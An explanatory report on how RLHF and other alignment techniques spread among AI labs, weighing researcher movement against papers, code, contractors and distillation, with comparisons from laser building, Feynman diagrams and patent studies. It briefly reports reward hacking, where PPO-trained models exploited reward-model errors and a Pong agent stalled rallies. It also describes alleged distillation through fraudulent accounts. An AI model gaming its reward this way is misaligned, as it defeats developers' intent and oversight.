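# How alignment techniques spread between AI organizations: the movement of researchers compared with publication

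## The techniques, the organizations and the routes between them

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system act as its developers or users intend, or for checking that it does. Researchers have proposed many, but only a few shape today's chatbots and agents. Those few came mostly from OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and Anthropic, and developers on several continents now use them. Diffusion is the spread of a technique from the organization that developed it to others that use it. When a second lab starts to use a first lab's method, it is hard to establish what passed between them and in what form. The second lab may have hired an engineer who had run the training before. Its staff may have read a paper, downloaded a code library or used the same data supplier. Or they may have collected a few million answers from the first lab's model and trained their own model on those.

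Several of these explanations often hold at once. In March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI had turned GPT-3, its 2020 language model, into InstructGPT, a version that followed instructions. According to a footnote on the first page, co-author Amanda Askell had by then moved to Anthropic, and co-author Paul Christiano to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Anyone at Anthropic curious about OpenAI's method that spring could read the paper or ask Askell. Anthropic used the method too, but this doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

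### RLHF in three steps

The method in that paper was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It addresses a problem left by pretraining, which teaches a language model only to predict the next piece of text, so the model continues a question when the user wants an answer. Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, gives an example in the RLHF Book. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush and then drifts into executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, which Lambert's team trained further from the same base model, answers in two sentences and stops. Post-training covers everything done to a model after pretraining, and RLHF was its central method in 2022.

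The first step was supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the company trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

Next comes the reward model, which stands in for the human judge. Labelers saw between four and nine outputs for the same prompt and ranked them, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. On these preference data, covering 33,000 prompts, OpenAI trained a separate model to read a prompt and a response and return a single number. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

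$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The formula rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance a judge prefers one item depends only on the difference between the two items' scores. If the reward model gives the chosen output 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the difference is 1.0. σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model gave the labeler's choice a 73% chance, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler had picked the other output, the same scores would have given that choice a 27% chance and a loss of 1.31, so training adjusts the model most on the pairs it gets wrong.

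A reward model's score approximates a judgment on which people often differ. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a side experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers whose data they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labelers 70% of the time.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model writes answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximize is

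$$\text{reward} - \beta \times \text{KL}(\text{trained model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as, and β is the penalty per unit of divergence. With a reward of 2.0, a β of 0.05 and a divergence of 10, the penalty is 0.5 and the net reward is 1.5. A further change that raised the reward to 2.3 but doubled the divergence to 20 would reduce the net reward to 1.3, so training would not favor it.

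Without the penalty, the model may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and sometimes it does so even with the penalty. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an earlier OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In two runs with their smallest model, the divergence climbed to about 50 and 85. At a β of 0.05, the penalties were 2.5 and 4.25 points, yet both runs had a higher net reward than the others. Their summaries were bad. A GPT model acting as judge preferred them to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and when the researchers read the outputs, they found whole sentences run together without spaces. Knowing to read the samples is a small piece of tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners have but leave out of their papers.

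Both formulas had appeared in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), eighteen months before InstructGPT (2022). The work around them has since grown so much that a lab that copied InstructGPT exactly would now have a very dated assistant. According to the RLHF Book, the Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Leading closed models go through many more rounds of training, and their developers have not published the full details.

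### Three other techniques

In constitution-style training, a model judges or revises outputs according to written principles, doing part of the work of human labelers. Anthropic introduced the method in 2022 as Constitutional AI. Preference judgments made by a model instead of a person are called AI feedback, and training on them is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

Interpretability research explains a model's behavior by what happens inside it. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the model's internal activity into separate, more readable features. Unlike RLHF, which shapes a model, interpretability is mainly a way to check one.

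In RLHF, labelers can reward good work only if they can recognize it. Scalable oversight addresses this limitation with methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. For example, two models might argue opposite sides before a human judge, or one model might point out errors in another's code.

### The organizations

- Google had two AI research groups, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, until it merged them into Google DeepMind in 2023.
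- OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015, trained GPT-3 and InstructGPT and released ChatGPT in November 2022.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models.
- Meta developed the Llama models and published their weights, so that outsiders could train them further.
- The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the nonprofit that Christiano started after leaving OpenAI. It works on alignment theory, and its evaluation team became a separate nonprofit, METR.
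- Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies among other things how to use AI models safely even if their training has failed to align them.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models and does alignment research of its own.
- The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (with its Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai and ByteDance.

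### What each route can carry

A technique has four parts. The first is the idea, which may fit on a page. The second is the working recipe, which is the settings, the order of the steps and the checks that make the idea succeed. The third is data and infrastructure, such as preference data and training software. The fourth is the judgment that the method deserves a year of a team's time. A lab can have any of these parts without the rest, and the five routes differ in which parts they transfer well.

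| Route | Idea | Working recipe | Data and infrastructure | Judgment about what to work on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of people | Yes | Yes, with the unwritten parts | Little; the new employer has to rebuild them | Yes |
| Publication | Yes | In part | Rarely | Weakly |
| Shared code and data | Yes, for those who read the code | Yes, for the version released | Yes | Weakly |
| Shared contractors | Hardly | Labeling practice only | Preference data and trained labelers | No |
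| Copying of model outputs | No | No | Training examples and scores | Hints at most |

The argument that techniques spread through people who change jobs is that nobody writes down some parts of a recipe. In May 2024 John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who still worked there, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that post-training takes "a lot of tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge". A mover (a researcher or engineer who changes employer and can bring a technique along) has the tacit knowledge, but would bring only a fragment of the organizational knowledge, which lies in how a few dozen people divide the work.

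Researchers who change organizations may matter even more for spreading judgment about which techniques are worth using. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published on RLHF by 2022, but according to the RLHF Book, many companies spent 2023 doubting that they needed it. A common view was that fine-tuning on good examples was enough. Someone who had seen RLHF work at OpenAI would presumably have argued otherwise from the start. Money also played a part. Lambert notes that open groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, which may have made them more willing to doubt the method.

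Papers spread ideas well, but they spread the practical details needed to use them less reliably. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, was published in May 2023, but no influential model used it until that autumn. Lambert writes that the breakthrough models all depended on finding a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how large a step each training update takes.

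A method can move much faster between teams that already have the skills. In one post-training method, a single model learns from several specialist models. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects AI, traces this method to MiMo Flash v2, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, in January 2026. DeepSeek's V4 used it by April. Three months is so short that DeepSeek may well have already been working on something similar, which release dates alone can't rule out.

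Code fills some of the gaps that papers leave. *OpenRLHF* (2024) is a free software framework that packages the three steps, so a newcomer can run them without writing the training loop. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's summarization work, they had its released code and preference data, and the code had the correct formula for the reward model's starting weights, which the paper had misprinted. Such help depends on what a company chooses to release, and when. Their reproduction appeared in 2024, four years after the original project, and they wrote that OpenAI's later instruction-following pipeline had proved hard for outsiders to reproduce.

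Contractors are the route with the least evidence. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 labelers through Upwork and Scale AI, two firms that also serve other customers. They gave the labelers an onboarding course and detailed written instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labelers could take habits from such a job to the next client, though nobody seems to have measured how often they do. Schulman told Patel that labelers might also paste tasks into a chatbot and submit its answers, so that one company's model is trained on the output of another's without either company intending it. He guessed that this might explain some of the similarity in how chatbots write.

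Organizations copy other models deliberately through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Much of this is ordinary practice. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee, and academics distill commercial models in their research. Tülu 3 drew openly on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Schulman thought in 2024 that smaller companies were probably cloning outputs to get started, and that doing so "catches you up to a large extent".

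The dispute is over copying that the model's owner forbids. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic is an interested party and relied largely on its own traffic records. In September 2026, three US security agencies made similar accusations against those companies and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). ByteDance, however, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 (Stan, *ByteDance banned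 AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, 2026). American developers also build products on Chinese open models (Hsiao, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, 2026).

Anthropic reports that some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which in effect made Claude a reward model for DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning. This matters more for alignment than the totals in Anthropic's account, because it means a lab can copy the preference judgments produced in RLHF's second step without learning how Anthropic arrived at them. Anthropic also argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards, but gives no test results to support this. A lab that collects Claude's answers at random also collects its refusals, so whether the safeguards carry over depends a good deal on what the lab asks for and what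 it discards.

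## How knowledge travels with people: evidence from other sciences and industries

John Schulman's remark that post-training takes a lot of tacit knowledge is an insider's impression, and AI labs give outsiders little chance to check it. Sociologists and economists have had better access in other fields. They can check whether a laser works, and they can use public patent records to trace who built on whose ideas.

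### Lasers that did not work

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler type before could build another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and then at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that several of the people he interviewed had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had got one to work that way.

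Some of this was deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish shows you have done something, but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more, which is an effective way to keep secrets when the visitor doesn't know what to ask.

But attempts also failed when nobody was hiding anything. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser has a big, heavy capacitor connected to its top electrode. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long. A long wire has high inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current, so the laser would not fire. The diagram showed which parts were connected, but not how long the wire should be. People who had visited a working laser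 had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode, and they built one too.

Experts could also insist on details that didn't matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to follow the equations could not make the electrodes. Another British group succeeded by filing the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins thought that the first group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its British neighbors. The people with working lasers did not fully understand why the lasers worked, so they could not have written complete instructions even if they had wanted to.

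Only four of the twelve transfers that Collins traced involved a long stay at another laboratory, and those were fellowships, student placements and working stays rather than hires. The others took place through visits and telephone calls. The important thing was contact with someone who had built the laser. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and failed. If AI is similar, a few conversations between friends at rival labs might transfer as much knowledge as a hire does, and outsiders would have no record of them.

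### Five kinds of unwritten knowledge

"Tacit knowledge" covers several different things. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, distinguished five kinds that scientists can pass on through personal contact:

- Concealed knowledge: experts keep a trick to themselves, or a journal has no room for it.
- Mismatched salience: expert and learner pay attention to different details, so one doesn't know what to mention and the other doesn't know what to ask.
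- Ostensive knowledge: someone has to point at the thing, or let the learner feel it, because words and pictures don't get it across.
- Unrecognized knowledge: experts do something important without realizing that it is important, and a visitor picks up the habit.
- Uncognized knowledge: people can do something, such as form a sentence in their native language, without knowing how they do it.

Publication can convey only some of these kinds of knowledge. A lab could choose to publish what it has concealed, but it can't deliberately publish knowledge it doesn't recognize. It may still release some of that knowledge by accident when it shares software, because a training script includes settings that its developers never thought worth mentioning. The laser builders had no equivalent to such a script. Even so, a script doesn't show what the team tried and abandoned, or what a run looks like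 when it starts to go wrong.

Collins also described how a difficult craft becomes routine. Scientists learn which details matter and write them down, more people learn the skill in person, and eventually someone packages the whole procedure, as OpenRLHF did for RLHF. If AI follows the same course, early adopters of a technique should need researchers who move from other organizations much more than late adopters do.

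Collins also studied measurements of sapphire, the material in his title. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire rings for an extraordinarily long time once set vibrating. Their figures for its quality factor, which is higher the more slowly the ringing dies away, went up to 400 million. Researchers elsewhere wanted sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, but until 1999 none of them had measured a quality factor above about 50 million, and some doubted the Russian results.

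In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow physicists spent three more weeks trying 20 ways of suspending a crystal the visitor had left them, but failed again. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and told them the crystal wasn't as good as he had said. They still believed him, because they had watched him work. In June 1999, during another visit, they measured a value above 100 million, and one of them later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

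For most of that year, the Glasgow group's main gain was confidence that the effect was real, which kept them going through months of failure. The companies that doubted RLHF in 2023 might have gained the same kind of confidence from a researcher who joined them from another organization.

### Feynman diagrams and the postdocs

The laser and the sapphire involved physical skill, which may be unusually hard to write down. Training a model is more like doing a long calculation, so Feynman diagrams, a technique from theoretical physics, may be a better comparison. They are simple line drawings of particles interacting, and each stands for one term in a calculation that may have hundreds. Richard Feynman presented them in the spring of 1948 at a private meeting of 28 theorists, and hardly anyone could follow him.

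Good written instructions appeared quickly. Freeman Dyson, a younger physicist who had spent months talking with Feynman, published step-by-step rules for drawing Feynman's diagrams and translating them into mathematics. That autumn Dyson had joined the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its new building wasn't finished, so he shared one office with 11 other junior theorists for much of the term. He taught them the method, and they then took jobs around the country and taught their own students.

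Kaiser, in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005), traced who used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, between 1949 and 1954. Postdocs from the Institute for Advanced Study, or people they had trained, submitted more than four-fifths of the articles with diagrams. All but two of the 114 authors either belonged to this network or had dealt directly with Feynman. Departments that had no contact with the postdocs did not use the diagrams, even years after Dyson's instructions were in print. One of Dyson's first converts advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody in town could teach him.

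The papers may still have helped, since the postdocs read Dyson's articles as well as talking to him. The departments that hired them were also presumably the ones most interested in this kind of physics, and might have taken up the diagrams anyway. The Pennsylvania student is evidence against that explanation, since he was interested and had the instructions. So is the Soviet Union, where physicists began to use the diagrams at anything like the usual pace only after face-to-face workshops with Americans resumed in the mid-1950s, though the Cold War may have hindered the exchange of journals too.

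Kaiser found that more than 80% of the authors who used Feynman diagrams were still students or postdocs when they started, and that older physicists mostly never learned. The method spread by teaching as much as by recruitment. It also changed as it spread, and within a few years students at Cornell were drawing diagrams that resembled one another's but differed from those at Columbia or Rochester.

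### What a firm gains when it hires an inventor

Economists have looked for the same effect in patents, which name their inventors and cite earlier patents. An inventor who appears on one company's patent and later on another's has probably changed jobs. If the new employer then cites the inventor's old work more often, the inventor may have brought some knowledge to the new job.

In an early study, Almeida and Kogut (1999) found that knowledge tended to circulate more locally in regions where engineers changed firms more often. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) found that inventors who had moved built on their former employer's ideas more than their new colleagues did. Hiring firms learned most when the recruit's expertise was far from what the firm already did. Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006) found that knowledge also flows back to the place an inventor has left, presumably through people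 who stayed in touch. An AI lab that loses a researcher might therefore keep learning from that person.

Firms hire people whose work they already find useful, so a simple comparison after the move is seriously biased. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2010) tried to remove this bias. They matched each of 3,976 patents from the 1980s whose inventors later changed firms with a patent from the same year and technology class whose inventor had not changed firms. They counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent before and after the move.

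| Citations per patent per year, from the hiring firm | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' earlier patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Matched patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |

Subtracting the second change from the first leaves 0.0246 extra citations a year. The preferred estimate, which also compares each patent with its own earlier record, is 0.0283, or 202% of the starting rate of 0.0140. The journal version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), reports about 219%. The relative increase is large, but a firm still cited a given patent only about once every 25 years, up from about once every 71.

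The "before" column shows that firms were already citing their future recruits' patents nearly three times as often as the matched ones. Looking only at the years after the move would attribute this existing interest to the hire. Singh and Agrawal acknowledge that even the corrected estimate may be too high, because a firm's turn to a new subject may lead it both to hire people and to start citing their work. In their first sample, citations had begun to rise gradually in the two years before the move.

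Almost half of the increase in citations came from recruits building on their own earlier inventions, so much of what looks like a company learning is the recruit continuing their previous work. Only about a third came from people at the firm who had never shared a patent with the recruit. The researchers had expected the recruit's role to shrink as colleagues learned, but it persisted.

Academic careers show a similar continuity. Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, followed 11,535 American professors who changed universities between 2011 and 2020. After the move, the number of publications stayed within about 5% of what each professor's earlier trend predicted, even for moves to more prestigious universities. The clearest change was a rise of about two percentage points in the share of coauthors who were new.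 An AI researcher who moves to a lab with far more computing power may well see a bigger change. But a burst of good work after a move is weak evidence that the move caused it, since many people move when their work is already going well.

### Counting AI workers

Large datasets now cover AI hiring itself. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to map moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. They classed a job as AI-related if its title or description contained a term from a list, and built separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of firms that hired the most accounted for 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022.

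This change made AI hiring more like hiring for other jobs, where the figure was about 83% throughout. The firms at the center of the AI network also changed more often. In the United States, 72.6% of them were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% for other jobs. Firms in more central positions had higher market valuations the following year than less central firms with similar numbers of AI staff.

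Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used more than 460 million job records and data on over 16,000 American companies to estimate how much a firm's productivity gains from the AI investments of the companies it hires from. They found an effect two to three times as large as for traditional information technology. Firms gained little, however, unless their recruits came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experiments. They attribute this to people in such companies becoming generalists, who have more to pass on.

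Both studies make it plausible that AI know-how moves with staff, but neither can show that any alignment technique spread this way. They count an engineer who ranked advertisements the same as one who trained reward models. A company's value may rise after it hires from Google because the new staff brought a method, or because investors view the hires favorably. Li and colleagues' data also stop in 2022, the year InstructGPT and ChatGPT were released, and their three networks leave out Chinese companies.

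### Four tests for a technique's route

Tracing a single technique means looking at particular labs, people and papers, and the main difficulty is that researchers who change labs also publish. A lab often hires researchers because its staff have read their papers, so it gets both the paper and the person. The researchers then publish from the new lab, and a third lab reads the result. The two routes can also depend on each other. Most British scientists first heard of the TEA laser from a short note in *New Scientist*, and then learned to build one through contact with people who had. They might not have tried without the note and would probably have failed without the contact, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage each contributed.

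Four tests can still narrow things down.

One clue is whether a lab adopted a method after a hire or after a paper. If the lab hired someone who knew the method and began using it before anyone had published it, the hire is the better explanation. If a paper had been out for two years and the lab took up the method three months after a hire, that also favors the hire, though less strongly, because the lab may have recruited the person for a project it had already chosen. These dates are hard to establish because labs announce their methods late or not at all, so the known date is usually that of an announcement, not of adoption.

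A shared author between the original paper and the adopter's first paper on the method is also good evidence that someone brought the technique along. Given Singh and Agrawal's result, though, it's worth checking whether colleagues later used the method without the mover. If they didn't, the technique hardly spread. Author lists in AI can also be very long, so a listed author may not have known how to run the training.

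The most direct evidence of where a technique came from is the adopter's own account. Kaiser relied partly on the acknowledgments in dissertations, and Collins on interviews. But Collins cites a theoretical physicist's observation that many scientists forget within six months who suggested an idea to them. Companies can also safely cite a public paper, while crediting what a recruit remembers from a previous employer could invite a lawsuit. These accounts probably make publication look more important than it was.

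The last test is whether anyone adopted the technique without a mover. A clear case would show that hiring was unnecessary, at least for that adopter, and the result would not be confounded by movers who also publish. Collins found no one who had built a laser from written sources alone, and Kaiser found almost no one in the *Physical Review* who had used the diagrams without personal contact. But the absence of a known mover doesn't establish that the adopter learned the technique from a paper. The adopter may have had help from visitors, contractors or released code, or may have trained on another model's outputs.

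## How RLHF spread from its 2017 origins to every frontier lab

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of RLHF together in a 2017 paper that did not involve chatbots. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind. The sixth co-author, Tom Brown, listed a Gmail address and no employer.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents on tasks that people can judge but can't easily write a scoring rule for. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Those choices trained a reward model, which was then used to train the agent. On eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons per task were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true score. The seven Atari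 games used 5,500 comparisons each. On some games the agent did about as well as one trained on the true score, but on Qbert it never got past the first level.

The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task that had no existing score. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. They calculated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

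Christiano and colleagues credited the basic idea to Riad Akrour and others, who had published it in 2012 and 2014 for much simpler tasks. Christiano's team made it work with deep neural networks and reported the problems they ran into. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so the rallies never ended. People had to keep judging the agent's behavior as it changed. Later projects at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each found a way to do this.

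### From games to language at OpenAI

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to GPT-2. Its eight authors, all listed as OpenAI employees, included Christiano, Amodei and Brown. In the easier task, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After training on 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time.

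Summaries were harder. With 60,000 comparisons, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the text and skip the irrelevant opening. Labelers liked the results better than summaries written by people, but no better than an article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some labelers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. When labelers and researchers picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, they agreed 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

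*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had nine authors, six of whom had been through this. The team trained the labelers, gave them regular feedback and kept checking how often they agreed with the researchers. Agreement reached 77% on pairs of summaries, slightly above the 73% among the researchers. These figures aren't comparable with the 46%, because choosing between two summaries is easier than choosing among four. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger with only supervised training, the figure was 43%.

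OpenAI published both the mistake and the fix, and released 64,832 of the comparisons. But outsiders learned of the fix only when the second paper appeared, months after the team had started using it. Keeping the same staff probably mattered a lot at this stage, when the unwritten part of the method was mainly about dealing with labelers.

InstructGPT, in March 2022, extended the method from summaries to instructions in general. By then Leike had left DeepMind for OpenAI, where he led the alignment team with Ryan Lowe. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Labelers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not the later steps.

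### Anthropic: movers and papers together

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI by 2021, and that December the new company published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). Using models with up to 52 billion parameters, the researchers compared methods simpler than RLHF, which they did not yet use to train an assistant. They started with a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant behaves well. They also found that training on ranked examples worked better than imitating good ones when quality came in degrees, as with summaries, but made little difference when an answer was simply right or wrong. They cited OpenAI's summarization work as evidence that human feedback could do much better than imitation.

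The RLHF assistant followed four months later, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, so that the reward model would learn what to avoid. Anthropic retrained the models about once a week and gave the new ones to the crowdworkers. In a final comparison, crowdworkers preferred the assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into this.

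The InstructGPT paper had come out only a month earlier, too late to have been Anthropic's source given how many rounds of data collection and training Bai and colleagues describe. Anthropic's staff could have learned the method from the summarization paper, which had been public since 2020. They also had colleagues who had helped develop it, as the author lists show.

| Researcher | RLHF papers at OpenAI or DeepMind | Anthropic's 2021 and 2022 papers | Later employer |
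|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 2017, 2019, 2020, 2022 | Neither | Alignment Research Center |
| Dario Amodei | 2017, 2019, 2020 | Both | Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | 2017 (no employer given), 2019 | Both | Anthropic |
| Jan Leike | 2017 at DeepMind, 2022 at OpenAI | Neither | Anthropic, from 2024 |
| Amanda Askell | 2022 | Both | Anthropic |
| Daniel Ziegler | 2019, 2020 | Neither | Redwood Research |
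| Jeff Wu | 2019, 2020, 2022 | Neither | Still at OpenAI in 2022 |
| Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe | 2020, 2022 | Neither | Still at OpenAI in 2022 |

Only three of the 31 authors on Bai and colleagues' paper, Amodei, Brown and Askell, had also been authors on one of OpenAI's RLHF papers. Several others had worked at OpenAI on different things. The first three authors, Yuntao Bai, Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse, were on none of those earlier papers. This is better evidence that the method spread than a paper written only by the researchers who moved would be, because it shows that new people were using the method within about a year.

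The new team at Anthropic also changed the method. Bai and colleagues skipped the supervised step on human-written answers, added training against harmful replies and updated the models far more often. They found that a reward model trained mainly for helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa, a problem Ouyang and colleagues had not explored. They therefore had to mix the two kinds of data. They also published their helpfulness comparisons straight away, which later helped Meta.

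### DeepMind and the rest of Google

Half of the 2017 paper's authors worked at DeepMind, so the lab didn't have to learn RLHF from elsewhere. Its researchers worked with OpenAI's again on *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which agents learned from human demonstrations as well as comparisons. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper, later moved to DeepMind and co-wrote the paper on Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot trained with RLHF. By then DeepMind had its own experience with the method, a researcher who had come from OpenAI, and all the published papers. The public record doesn't show how much each contributed to Sparrow.

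Google's other AI research group was slow to adopt the method. LaMDA, Google's main chatbot project in early 2022, learned from human ratings without reinforcement learning, as Bai and colleagues noted. Its raters scored each reply on its own instead of choosing between two. Google already owned a lab that had worked on RLHF for five years, so common ownership was evidently not enough to spread the technique, though LaMDA's developers may have known about RLHF and thought it unnecessary.

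Google's adoption of RLHF after ChatGPT is harder to trace. Meta's researchers listed Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, among the products that companies had heavily fine-tuned to human preferences, but they were outsiders and did not say how Google had done it. Google's December 2023 report on its first Gemini models described a reward model and RLHF. DeepMind's staff may have brought the method to Google's products after DeepMind merged with Google Brain that year, but by then textbook accounts of ChatGPT also described it.

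People also moved in the other direction. Amodei worked at Google Brain before joining OpenAI. In 2022 Barret Zoph, Liam Fedus and Luke Metz left Google Brain for OpenAI, which credited all three on ChatGPT. OpenAI already had RLHF, so they didn't introduce it, but their experience of training very large models may have helped OpenAI apply it.

### Meta: learning without the original team

Meta is the best test of whether a lab could learn RLHF without hiring the people who had developed it. In July 2023, Meta released a chat model along with the paper *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023). It had trained the model on 1,418,091 comparisons that it had paid for. None of the paper's 68 authors had co-written any of the OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic papers above.

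Author lists can miss people. Meta's doesn't give previous employers, and someone on it may have seen RLHF at another lab without publishing on it. At least one of the project's leaders, Sharan Narang, had come from Google, but his best-known work there was on PaLM, a large model that Google introduced without RLHF. The acknowledgments give little reason to think that a veteran of OpenAI's team ran the project. They thank Vijai Mohan for discussions about RLHF that inspired one of the charts.

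Thomas Scialom, who led Llama 2's post-training, did his doctorate on generating text with reinforcement learning. In July 2024 he told the podcast Latent Space that OpenAI's original RLHF paper had inspired some of that research. A university couldn't pay people to make comparisons, so he had used a second model in place of the human judge. He therefore came to Llama 2 with years of practice in a closely related method. A reader who already has most of the skills, as he did, may not need a teacher in the way Kaiser's physicists needed one to learn Feynman diagrams.

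Before Llama 2, Scialom and others had made a dataset called Unnatural Instructions by having an OpenAI model write both the instructions and the answers. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), he called this a kind of distillation and a temporary solution for people without a good instruction-following model. For Llama 2, Meta started again and bought its own data.

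Touvron and colleagues at Meta used other labs' work to build Llama 2-Chat. They took the basic formula for the reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and cited Anthropic for sampling several answers and choosing the one with the highest reward. While they waited for their own comparisons, they began training the reward models on public data, including about 190,000 comparisons from OpenAI and 166,000 from Anthropic. They kept using this data after Meta's arrived, partly because they hoped variety would make the reward model harder to exploit.

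But the papers left out the quantities needed to apply the method. Scialom told Latent Space that the team had no idea whether it needed 100,000 comparisons, a million or 10 million, or how often to retrain. He said the team "had to reinvent the wheel" because "no one published the details".

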